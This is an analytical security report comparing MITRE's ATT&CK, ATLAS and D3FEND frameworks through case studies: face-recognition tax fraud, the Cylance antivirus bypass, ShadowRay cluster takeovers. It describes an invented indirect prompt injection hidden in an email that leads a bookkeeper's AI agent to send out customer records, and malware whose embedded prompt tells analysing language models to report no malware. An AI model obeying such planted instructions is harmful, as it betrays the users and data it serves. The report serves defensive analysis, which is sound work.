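| User Account Permissions | Isolate | restricts User Account | The account opens only the files that the bookkeeper needs |
| Account Locking | Evict | disables User Account | The firm shuts the intruder out |
| Restore User Account Access | Restore | restores User Account | The bookkeeper can work again |
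| Unlock Account | Restore | restores User Account | The firm lifts the lock |

"Agent" in Agent Authentication means any person or program that acts in a system, and the idea behind the entry long predates AI agents.

The list is a good prompt for a planning meeting. It covers six of D3FEND's seven columns, so a firm that had thought only about stronger passwords would be reminded to limit what each account can open. But it is not a plan, because its nine entries don't give the order in which to act. If the firm unlocks the account before changing the stolen password, the intruder can log in again.

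The list also has no Detect entry for cloud accounts, although ATT&CK has a sub-technique for their misuse (T1078.004) and D3FEND has a matching Cloud User Account artifact. Both Detect entries concern other kinds of account, so a firm that keeps its files in the cloud would have to adapt one of them or look outside the list. Credential Revocation, which cancels the stolen password, is missing too, presumably because it acts on the credential and not on the account.

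### What a link leaves open

A D3FEND link means that an attack and a countermeasure involve the same or related artifacts, not that the countermeasure works against the attack. For example, in Account Access Removal (T1531), an adversary locks legitimate users out of their accounts. D3FEND links this attack to Account Locking because the attack modifies the User Account artifact and the countermeasure disables it, but locking more accounts would help the adversary.

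D3FEND links Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539) to Multi-factor Authentication because a session cookie is a kind of credential. However, an adversary who steals the cookie can often skip both the password and the second factor. A firm that took the link as a recommendation might spend money on a defence that this attack is meant to bypass.

D3FEND's relations help to sort out such cases. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) groups the attack relations by whether the adversary alters, creates, exploits or removes an artifact, and the defensive relations by purpose, such as removing an artifact, blocking access to it or restoring it. Software could then suggest disabling an account an adversary is using but restoring one an adversary has disabled. The relations also distinguish certain effects from possible ones. In MITRE's data for Credentials from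 Password Stores (T1555), the technique "accesses" a password store but only "may-invoke" the operating system's function for reading a file.

Kaloroumakis and Smith say the inference holds only if the statements about attacks, defences and artifacts are accurate. Some of these statements look wrong. For example, the data for T1555 connect it to Initial Access and Execution, among other tactics, although its tactic in ATT&CK is Credential Access. Such an error may not change which countermeasures appear, but it would mislead anyone who filtered the results by tactic.

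D3FEND has little evidence on how well its countermeasures work. Kaloroumakis and Smith chose to catalogue approaches "whether yet practiced or not", and they report that 40% of patented US inventions are not used, though many recent ones may soon be. An entry may therefore describe a defence that nobody has deployed. Their paper doesn't test whether organisations that use D3FEND choose better defences. They report positive feedback from MITRE's own experts on an early version and call for further validation in practice.

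### Twenty-five ATLAS techniques without artifacts

MITRE imported the ATLAS techniques into D3FEND on 16 December 2025 and updated them on 31 July 2026, according to its change log. The July release also extended D3FEND's search and inference features to ATLAS. In principle, analysts can now look up an attack on AI the same way they would look up Valid Accounts.

The lookup fails at the first step for LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). On 21 September 2026, MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique had a definition followed by a notice that there are "no artifacts defined on this offensive technique (yet)". Without an artifact, the software has nothing to match with a countermeasure. The page for the Indirect form was the same on 25 October.

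The problem extends beyond prompt injection. In late August, MITRE's D3FEND pages for the ATLAS techniques *Poison Training Data*, *AI Supply Chain Compromise* and *Valid Accounts* carried the same notice, as did every other page in this sample.

| Kind of attack | ATLAS techniques without artifacts in D3FEND | Dates of the pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), Indirect (AML.T0051.001), Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | 26 August to 25 October |
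| Poisoned data and models | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019), Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058), Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | 24 to 26 August |
| Supply chain and malicious files | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) and its sub-techniques Hardware, Data and Model; Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000), Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001), AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), AI Artifacts (AML.T0112.001) | 23 to 26 August |
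| Research, discovery and collection | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001), Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007), Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013), AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | 23 to 26 August |
| Accounts and software flaws, all with an ATT&CK reference | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), Establish Accounts (AML.T0021), Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106), Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) | 24 to 26 August |

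None of the 25 ATLAS techniques checked has artifact mappings. The sample isn't random and covers about a seventh of ATLAS, with few of the newer techniques against AI agents. But the change log, which runs to September 2026, has no entry for artifact mappings of ATLAS techniques, so the rest are probably unmapped too.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, for Valid Accounts. MITRE had already recorded that the ATT&CK version of this technique uses a User Account, but the ATLAS version didn't inherit that statement. The version in the industrial-systems matrix does have a graph on its D3FEND page. A program that looked up all three would find defences for every version except the ATLAS one, and its user might wrongly conclude that nothing can be done about stolen accounts in AI systems.

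Lack of time or priority may explain much of the gap. In December 2025, MITRE also imported ATT&CK's mobile and industrial techniques and the techniques in SPARTA, the catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. It had extended the SPARTA mappings by March 2026 and added mappings for the industrial techniques in July. It also created many new artifacts for these domains, including satellites, radio equipment and clocks. The change log lists nothing comparable for AI.

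Missing artifacts are probably part of the explanation too. In one SPARTA attack, an adversary poisons the data used to train a spacecraft's security model. The D3FEND page for this attack, *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, carries the same notice as the ATLAS pages, even though MITRE has mapped other SPARTA techniques.

### Two ways round the gap

An analyst who gets an empty result can follow the technique's ATT&CK reference to a technique that D3FEND has mapped, or use the mitigations in ATLAS. The two routes tend to help with different attacks. The right-hand column below comes from PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, so it may not match the latest ATLAS release.

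| ATLAS technique | Through the ATT&CK reference | Mitigations in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | T1078, with countermeasures | None |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | T1190, with countermeasures to browse in a graph | None |
| Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | T1585, apparently without artifacts | None |
| Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | No reference | Six |
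| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | No reference | Several, including AI Bill of Materials and Verify AI Artifacts |

For attacks that ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK, following the reference to the ATT&CK technique is the better way to find countermeasures. This misses whatever ATLAS added. For example, ATLAS includes stolen API keys in Valid Accounts, but the nine countermeasures for the ATT&CK version, T1078, concern user accounts. An analyst dealing with a stolen key should also look up Credential in D3FEND to find measures such as Credential Revocation.

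The route also works only if the reference is correct. Anyone who followed the mistaken reference in Exploitation for Credential Access would get countermeasures for the wrong attack. They might not notice the error, because that attack also involves software flaws.

Most ATLAS techniques have no reference, so an analyst has to rely on the ATLAS mitigations for them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that four of these mitigations, including verifying AI artifacts and controlling access to models, apply directly to attacks on training and the supply chain. However, a mitigation can apply to an attack without being effective against it.

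Neither route helps with Establish Accounts, in which an adversary opens accounts with online services to prepare for an attack. Much of this happens on other companies' systems, where the targeted firm can't lock or monitor the accounts, so the empty result may reflect a real limit on what the firm can do.

The AI techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026 may eventually make the first route more useful. MITRE would still have to import them into D3FEND, whose July release updated ATT&CK only to version 19, and then record which artifacts they involve. D3FEND can also lag behind ATLAS. Its July release imported ATLAS version 2026.06, so it would not have included Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which MITRE added to ATLAS on the day of that release.

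### What each kind of defensive entry tells a defender

The four kinds of defensive entry in the three catalogues serve different purposes and are not interchangeable. The ATT&CK examples in the table come from MITRE's *Valid Accounts: Domain Accounts*, which covers the misuse of an organisation's centrally managed accounts. The ATLAS example comes from PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry for compromised training data.

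| Entry | Link to the attack | Example | What a defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK mitigation | MITRE's direct judgement | User Account Management (M1018) | What to do: review accounts regularly and remove those that nobody needs |
| ATT&CK detection strategy | MITRE's direct judgement | Abuse of Domain Accounts (DET0210) | What to look for: logins at odd hours, or from distant places at the same time |
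| ATLAS mitigation | MITRE's direct judgement | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | What to do and when: find and remove poisoned data before and during its preparation |
| D3FEND countermeasure | Inference through an artifact | Account Locking | What a defence does, and to which artifact |

For a small firm, the ATT&CK mitigation is usually the best place to start because it gives advice the firm can act on directly, such as deleting old accounts. The detection strategy is for whoever writes the alarm rules, and that person still has to decide what counts as "odd hours", since the answer differs for a bookkeeper and a night-shift nurse.

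D3FEND is more useful for comparing products or checking whether existing ones overlap. If two products perform Domain Account Monitoring, a firm may not need both. D3FEND's entries are too general to use as instructions, but they describe function more precisely than a mitigation such as User Account Management, which covers several activities.

D3FEND also deliberately leaves out some good advice. The ATT&CK page recommends training staff to reject login prompts they didn't expect. Kaloroumakis and Smith exclude security training from D3FEND because it doesn't act directly on a digital artifact, although they include password policy, which changes how systems are configured. A team that planned its defences from D3FEND alone could therefore overlook staff training.

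ATLAS also labels each mitigation with the stages of a model's life where it applies, such as data preparation or model evaluation, and classifies it as policy, ordinary cybersecurity or machine learning. The stages matter because different people do the work at each one. The security team can check the integrity of a downloaded model, but removing poisoned examples needs someone who understands the data. ATLAS doesn't separate its mitigations into prevention and detection as ATT&CK does. For example, PromptRiskDB lists guardrails as a mitigation for supply chain attacks because they can detect harmful code in a model's output.

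MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* page includes a mapping from ATT&CK mitigations to D3FEND techniques, and similar mappings for two sets of US government security controls. As of spring 2026, the page had no mapping for ATLAS mitigations. With one, an analyst could go from an ATLAS mitigation such as Verify AI Artifacts to the relevant D3FEND countermeasures without waiting for MITRE to map every ATLAS attack. None of the four kinds of entry includes a measured success rate.

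### Artifacts for an AI extension

D3FEND's definition of a digital artifact is broad enough to cover model weights, prompts and training sets, because they all carry information in a computer system and adversaries and defenders already interact with them. ATLAS provides a starting list of AI artifacts. *AI Artifact Collection* lists models, datasets and the records produced when people use a model. *Discover AI Artifacts* adds the software used for training, container registries (stores of packaged software) and collections of ready-made models.

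Training sets look like the easiest artifact to add. MITRE's 2024 list of artifacts has Database, Database File and Database Record, but no Dataset. If MITRE added a Training Dataset class, it could record that Poison Training Data modifies a training dataset and that a countermeasure for checking or cleaning data analyses one. D3FEND's existing inference would then link the attack to the countermeasure. If MITRE made the new class a kind of database, D3FEND would also return countermeasures for databases, but this might produce misleading links because many training sets are folders of files.

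Model weights are harder, because a downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. Some file formats can run code when a program loads the model, so an adversary can hide ordinary malware in the file, which MITRE covers in *AI Artifacts*. The weights can also contain a backdoor even if the file has no malware, as in *Poison AI Model*. Scanning the file for malicious code may stop the first attack but would miss the second. If D3FEND had only one artifact for both the file and the weights, it would link the scan to the backdoor too. MITRE would need at least a Model File artifact and, as a part of it, a Model Weights artifact.

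D3FEND can represent such parts, since Kaloroumakis and Smith allow one artifact to contain others. Prompts would need this feature even more, because the text that reaches the bookkeeper's agent combines the developer's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the contents of an email. In an indirect prompt injection, the adversary controls only the email. If D3FEND had a single Prompt artifact, it would treat this attack the same as one where the user types the malicious instruction. Separate artifacts for instructions, user input and retrieved content would let D3FEND link indirect injection to measures that screen or isolate what the agent reads.

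Attacks through ordinary queries are a further difficulty. In MITRE's *Discover AI Model Ontology*, an adversary may send a model repeated inputs to learn which categories it can recognise. This alters neither the weights nor the training set, so the relevant artifacts are the queries, the outputs and the log that records them. A single query would look harmless, but a pattern across thousands may reveal the adversary, so D3FEND would probably need an artifact for a user's query history.

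Each new artifact would also need countermeasures. MITRE could find these the way it found the first ones, by reading patents and papers, this time on AI defences, and grouping them by function. SPARTA's older entry on poisoned training data, *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), suggests what some might be. It advises developers to block or detect malicious inputs before training because, it says, repairing a poisoned model is very difficult. It also mentions validity checks and repeated testing over time.

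No published proposal seems to do all this for D3FEND. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* extends D3FEND to automate responses to attacks, but it adds no AI artifacts. MITRE's notices on the ATLAS pages invite outside contributions, and MITRE's additions for industrial and space systems are a reasonable model to follow.

Until someone does the work, a team can make the inference by hand, starting from the artifacts rather than the ATLAS technique. The white-text attack on the bookkeeper's agent involves an incoming email, the account the agent uses to search the file server, the customer records and an outgoing email. D3FEND has countermeasures for several of these. Email Filtering might remove the message, although a filter designed for malicious attachments could well miss it. User Account Permissions is more dependable, because if the agent's account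 can't open the customer records, the agent can't send them to the adversary, whatever instructions the email contains.

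## Fraud against a tax authority's face recognition system

The attack on the bookkeeper's agent is invented, but criminals have defrauded a real organisation by deceiving a model through its ordinary input. From 2018, fraudsters in Shanghai used other people's identities to issue false invoices through the local tax system. The system checked each user's face through a phone camera, and the fraudsters passed this check by sending videos made from strangers' photographs. Neither MITRE nor the prosecutors describe a break-in at the tax office.

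MITRE records the case in ATLAS as Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System (AML.CS0004). A security team at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, reported it. MITRE created the entry in December 2020, and Shanghai prosecutors posted a notice about the case the following month.

### Where the accounts differ

MITRE's 2023 fact sheet on ATLAS mentions "losses of over $77 million", and according to the data file, two people fraudulently collected that sum. The prosecutors' figure, however, is the value of the false invoices, which South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a news story from March 2021, gives as 500 million yuan, then $76.2 million. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, a later report on the same district's prosecutors, also gives a total of more than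 500 million yuan. At Zhu's exchange rate, 500 million yuan is $77.4 million, so MITRE's figure is almost certainly the invoice total in dollars.

A false invoice lets its buyer claim a purchase that never happened. The seller would normally charge only a fraction of the invoice's face value, and the public would lose whatever tax the buyers avoided. None of these accounts gives the sellers' earnings or the lost tax, so the $77 million face value is a poor basis for estimating the cost of a similar attack.

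The accounts also disagree about who did what. In MITRE's version, two people ran the whole scheme, from the shell company to the invoices. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on what is apparently the same case, describes the face forgers as suppliers. They got the invoice fraudsters through the tax system's check and did the same for other people in payment, security and government service apps. The court convicted the forgers of infringing citizens' personal information. According to Zhu, two people went to jail and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan, or about $10,800.

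This difference affects a threat model because, if Yuan's version is right, a bank with a similar face check could have faced the same forgers, even though it had nothing to do with tax invoices.

### The steps in ATLAS and in ATT&CK

MITRE divides the fraud into eight steps. The last column shows how an analyst might label each one using only ATT&CK.

| What the fraudsters did | ATLAS tactic and technique | Closest ATT&CK technique |
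|---|---|---|
| Bought identity details and face photos on an online black market | Reconnaissance: Gather Victim Identity Information (AML.T0087) | Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589) |
| Registered accounts in the tax system under those identities | Resource Development: Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | Establish Accounts (T1585) |
| Bought customised low-end phones | Resource Development: Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001) | Acquire Infrastructure (T1583), loosely |
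| Obtained modified Android systems and a virtual camera app | Resource Development: Software Tools (AML.T0016.001) | Tool (T1588.002) |
| Obtained software that turns photos into videos, with effects such as blinking | Resource Development: Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) | Tool (T1588.002) |
| Presented a video to the face recognition service | AI Model Access: AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | None |
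| Passed the face check as someone else | Initial Access: Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | None |
| Sent invoices to supposed clients | Impact: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Financial Theft (T1657), in part |

ATT&CK covers the preparation fairly well, because buying data and tools is much the same whatever the target. Some of the matches are loose, though. Acquire Infrastructure mainly covers servers, domains and online services, not phones. Establish Accounts usually refers to accounts on other companies' services, but here the accounts were in the tax authority's own system, where it could examine them.

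ATT&CK has no match for the two steps that made the fraud possible. Impersonation involves persuading a person, and Valid Accounts involves misusing an existing account, whereas the fraudsters opened their own. Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) comes closer, since the face check was open to the public and had a weakness. However, that technique is meant for software bugs and misconfigurations, so using it would lead the tax office to look for a patch. The model may have had no bug of that kind, since it was given a convincing video of a face and recognised the face.

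Prompt injection, one of the techniques MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026, wouldn't describe this fraud either, because the fraudsters gave the model a false picture rather than instructions.

ATLAS's labels are also imperfect. MITRE defines Adversarial AI Attack Implementations mainly as published code for attacking models. Software that animates photographs fits only because the definition also allows tools made for other purposes. ATLAS now has a Generate Deepfakes technique (AML.T0088), which would describe making the videos, but the case study doesn't use it.

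### What the tax office's security team would have seen

Monitoring the tax office's network for every technique in ATT&CK might not have detected the fraud, because it didn't require malware on the office's machines or a stolen staff password. Most of the preparation happened elsewhere, on a black market and on the fraudsters' own phones. Opening the accounts would have looked like taxpayers signing up. The system would then have shown a successful identity check, followed by a company issuing invoices, all of which is normal use.

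An investigator who trusted the record of the face check would have wrongly concluded that the real person had logged in. One suspect said, "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera." According to the South China Morning Post, the videos showed faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths, movements meant to show that a live person is present and not a photograph.

The office would have had a better chance of noticing the fraud by looking at how people used the accounts. For example, one phone might have verified several people, or a new company might have issued invoices far larger than its business could explain. This is consistent with Yuan's report that the face forgery emerged from an investigation into the false invoices.

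A threat model that covers only how an adversary could get into the network will therefore miss this kind of attack. For each AI model that makes decisions, the team also needs to ask what an ordinary user could gain from a wrong decision.

### Defences, and where to find them

No single framework has all the relevant defences. The ATLAS technique Evade AI Model has no reference to an ATT&CK technique that an analyst could look up in D3FEND, so the analyst has to search each catalogue separately.

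| Defence | Framework | Use against this fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection (AML.M0034) | ATLAS | Look for signs that software generated the video, such as unnatural facial movements |
| AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | ATLAS | Keep the model's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can look for reused faces |
| Attestation (M1002) | ATT&CK Mobile | Refuse phones that can't prove their operating system is unmodified |
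| Account Locking | D3FEND | Shut the false accounts once the office has found them |

Deepfake Detection is the most specific of these, and MITRE lists biometric verification as an important use. MITRE added it in November 2025, almost five years after creating the case study. The detector may itself be a model, so a better forgery could deceive it too. Attestation checks the phone, so it doesn't depend on how realistic the video is. It would probably have seriously hindered fraudsters who relied on modified Android systems, but it could also lock out honest taxpayers with old or unusual phones.

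D3FEND also lists Biometric Authentication, the kind of check the fraudsters passed, as a countermeasure, so a firm could truthfully record that it has this defence and still be open to the attack. Multi-factor Authentication might not help much either, since someone who opens an account in a stranger's name can often register their own phone as the second factor.

Another ATLAS case shows the limits of all these measures. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. To pass identity checks by the company ID.me, he obtained forged driving licences with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. A deepfake detector would have found nothing because the selfies were genuine, and he did not need to tamper with a phone. Checking the licences against the issuing authority's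 records would have been more useful.

The tax office could also have limited how much a new company could invoice before someone reviewed it. This would have reduced the damage however the fraudsters passed the face check. But the three catalogues are not designed to supply fraud prevention rules like this one.

### The Cylance bypass: deception within an ordinary intrusion

In 2019, researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber deceived Cylance, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious. They found that adding certain text from a harmless program to a malicious file could make Cylance accept it, even though the malicious program itself was unchanged.

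In MITRE's ATLAS entry (AML.CS0003), the researchers first studied Cylance's patents and public talks. They then used the product's detailed logs to learn how it scored files, and discovered a second model that could overrule the main one. The text they added caused the second model to overrule the main model's verdict.

Estimates of how well this worked vary. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported success with all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the reported rate at about 85% and Cylance's own result at 50%. It considers the effort for an attacker low in either case. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker whose first file is blocked can try another.

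The date in ATLAS is also uncertain. MITRE gives 7 September 2019, but Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, dates Skylight's report to 18 July. Loeb also criticises Skylight for publishing without first telling Cylance, leaving the company no time to prepare a fix.

MITRE uses Evade AI Model for both the Cylance case and the tax fraud, but under different tactics. For Cylance the tactic is Defense Evasion, because getting past the antivirus product is only one step in an intrusion. The adversary still has to deliver the file, get it to run, and steal or damage something. ATT&CK describes those steps, and a defender who misses the file may still detect the program when it contacts the adversary's server. ATT&CK can also describe the change to the file, as Binary Padding (T1027.001), but not why the change misled the model. In the tax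 fraud, passing the face check gave the fraudsters everything they needed, and there was no later intrusion to detect.

In a 2022 case in ATLAS, criminals altered company logos on fake login pages so that a commercial detector wouldn't recognise the brands (AML.CS0032). The altered pages deceived the model that compared their appearance, but other parts of the detector still flagged them. This detector's components worked together better than Cylance's models, the second of which could cancel a correct warning from the first.

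### Similar attacks in 2025 and 2026

The Shanghai fraud and the Cylance bypass are old cases, and neither shows how well current products resist such attacks. But criminals still deceive face checks, and the tools have become easier to buy. In November 2025, MITRE added two closely related cases from 2024 to ATLAS. In one, a red team from the identity-checking company iProov showed that it could insert face-swapped images into a mobile app's camera feed and pass the app's tests for a live person (AML.CS0033). The other concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that makes false identity documents and matching selfie videos (AML.CS0034). MITRE classes ProKYC as an incident, although the steps it lists describe how a criminal could use the tool, not a particular theft.

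The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. He stole little relative to the amount of data he held, so the number of records a criminal has is a poor guide to the loss.

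The other case is closer to Yuan's description of the Shanghai forgers as suppliers. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), police in Qingdao broke up a network in March 2026 that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos, which fraudsters used to register false accounts and run scams. The OECD monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so the details of both cases need checking against court or police records.

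Malware authors have also begun to target detectors that use language models. In June 2025, the security firm Check Point found a prototype malicious program containing a prompt injection that instructed any language model examining it to report no malware (AML.CS0043). The aim was the same as in the Cylance bypass, but the injection failed on the models Check Point tested. The program was also unfinished, as it collected files from the victim's computer but did not send them anywhere.

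## ShadowRay: the takeover of AI computing clusters through an open interface

In the ShadowRay attacks, intruders took over machines that companies used for AI work and mined cryptocurrency on them. They mostly left the models alone, unlike the Shanghai fraudsters, who deceived a model without breaking into the computers that ran it.

Ray is free software that spreads a program's work over many computers, which together form a cluster. The largest language models don't fit in the memory of one machine, so developers use Ray to train and run them on many at once. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, the March 2024 report that made the attacks public, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

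Users submit work to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, which receives commands over the network and runs them. A command can be almost anything, since Ray is designed to run whatever code its users write. The API had no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit a job without stealing a password or writing sophisticated code.

This is reasonably safe if only the firm's own staff can reach the interface. But many ready-made templates for installing Ray configured its dashboard, the web page for managing a cluster, to accept connections from every network the machine was on. If the machine was reachable from the internet, the interface was too.

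### A flaw or a configuration mistake

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and its maintainers soon fixed four. The fifth, the missing login, became CVE-2023-48022 in the public register of software flaws, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the record in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, includes the maintainers' objection that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

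In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company behind Ray, described the five reported issues as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. When the attacks became public, Anyscale published *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, which attributed them to misconfigured clusters. It also noted that Anyscale's hosted service requires a login, and offered a tool for checking whether a cluster is open to the internet.

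The company has a point, since Ray is meant to run other people's code and the company told users in the documentation to isolate their clusters. But that warning is weak protection when the installation templates, and even Ray's official guide for one common platform, led users to open the dashboard to every network. The industry experts whom Oligo Security asked didn't know that the dashboard included the Jobs API. The company had also agreed that Ray should eventually have a login, but postponed it because the change was complex and might break existing programs.

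The dispute left many users unaware of the risk. The register marked the entry "disputed", which means only that its operators took no side, but many scanning tools skip disputed entries. A firm could scan its clusters and get a clean result while they were still open to anyone. Google's database had no entry for the flaw in March 2024, though it does now. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has let users require a token, a secret string that programs must present. The token is optional, so upgrading alone may not close the interface. GitLab's database of flaws links to the instructions for requiring one.

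Whether this is a bug or a misconfiguration matters little to an analyst using ATT&CK, because Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) covers both. It matters more to the people who run the cluster, because they would wait for a patch if this were a bug, but they need a firewall instead.

### What the intruders took in 2023 and 2024

Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters, with thousands of servers in total. The earliest trace was a remote command line opened on 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw received a CVE number. The victims included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities.

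The evidence is strongest for cryptocurrency mining. The miners ran on graphics processors, expensive chips that AI work also needs. One intruder ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a mining pool, whose members share rewards. The clusters' job histories also show that intruders printed the file where Linux stores hashed passwords.

The machines also held readable keys to OpenAI accounts, payment services, company chat, production databases and cloud accounts. Some held keys to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An intruder who controlled a machine could have copied all the keys on it, but Oligo Security reports no case in which an intruder used a key to alter a model or empty an account.

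The firm's best-known figure is its estimate that the machines and computing power that intruders might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The firm based this on the price of renting such machines, which could reach $858,480 a year each. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate helps explain why the clusters attracted intruders, but it doesn't measure what the victims lost or the miners earned.

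### ShadowRay 2.0

The interface was still open on many clusters in November 2025, when *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign by different attackers. The two researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. Some of the 230,000 were decoys for attackers, and the researchers had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. The number of victims is unknown. Both researchers work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

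The new intruders sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server the intruders were watching, so they knew where to send the real attack. They then used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster.

The program used about 60% of the processors, few enough to escape notice, and ran under the name of a Linux system process. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory was in use. Other gangs had found the same clusters, so the program also shut down rival mining programs and blocked their access to mining pools.

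Compromised machines checked for a new version of the program every 15 minutes. The intruders kept it on a public code-hosting site, which removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

The evidence of theft is clearer this time. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the intruders took credentials that gave full control of a company's production database. One server had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, though the researchers don't show that anyone copied them. Besides mining, some intruders used the machines to flood other websites with connections, possibly to disrupt rival miners, and some used them to search for further Ray clusters to attack.

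### The incident in ATT&CK and in ATLAS

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), the ATT&CK entry for the first campaign (C0045), lists ten techniques. The ATLAS case study (AML.CS0023) divides the same campaign into seven steps. The table contains all of them. Where the ATT&CK entry has no technique for an ATLAS step, the middle column gives a suggested technique.

| What the intruders did or could have done | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
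|---|---|---|
| Searched the internet for Ray servers | Not listed; Active Scanning (T1595) fits | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) |
| Obtained mining software and a tool for checking which commands had run | Tool (T1588.002) | Not listed |
| Submitted jobs through the open interface | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) |
| Ran disguised code that revealed the machine's address | Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013), System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | Not listed |
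| Opened remote command lines | Python (T1059.006), Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) | Evidence for Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| Downloaded a program for gaining full control of a machine | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | Not listed |
| Read the file of scrambled passwords | /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | Not listed |
| Could collect readable keys to AI, payment and cloud services | Not listed; Unsecured Credentials (T1552) fits | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
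| Could collect models and training data | Not listed; Data from Local System (T1005) fits loosely | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) |
| Could send out what they had collected | Not listed; Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) fits | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) |
| Could replace a victim's published models | Not listed; Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) fits loosely | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) |
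| Downloaded miners and used the victim's processors | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), Compute Hijacking (T1496.001) | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) |

ATT&CK has a suitable technique for nearly everything the intruders are known to have done, but one of MITRE's choices is doubtful. Unix Shell Configuration Modification means changing the file that Linux reads when a command line starts, but MITRE applies it to intruders who only ran commands. The technique would fit ShadowRay 2.0 better, because those intruders did change that file.

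ATT&CK also has techniques for most of the second campaign's other actions. The update check every 15 minutes is Cron (T1053.003), the false process name is Masquerading (T1036), and the flood of connections is Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499). Using Ray's scheduler to reach every machine fits Software Deployment Tools (T1072) fairly well, although that technique mainly covers the tools administrators use to manage a company's computers.

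ATLAS is less useful for detecting the attack. In this case it has no entry for the disguised code, the password file or the miner, and MITRE words several of its steps as things adversaries "could" do. It is more useful for showing the harm the attack could cause. A team working only from the ATT&CK entry might remove the miner, change the machine's passwords and close the case. The ATLAS steps would prompt the team to also cancel its Hugging Face keys and check whether anyone had replaced its published models. An intruder with a copied key could replace a model weeks after the clean-up, and the damage would then reach everyone who downloaded it.

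### Whether D3FEND's countermeasures would have helped

D3FEND suits attacks like this one because they involve network traffic, files and credentials, which it already defines as artifacts. The table shows two of the ATT&CK techniques, matched by hand with D3FEND countermeasures that act on the artifacts involved.

| ATT&CK technique | D3FEND countermeasure | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Inbound Traffic Filtering | Strong: a firewall rule would have kept outsiders away from the interface |
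| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Proxy-based Web Server Access Mediation | Strong, if the proxy required a login |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Software Update | None at the time, as no version fixed the problem |
| /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | Local File Permissions | Weak: many clusters ran jobs with full administrator rights |
| /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008) | Credential Revocation | Useful afterwards, if it included every key on the machine |

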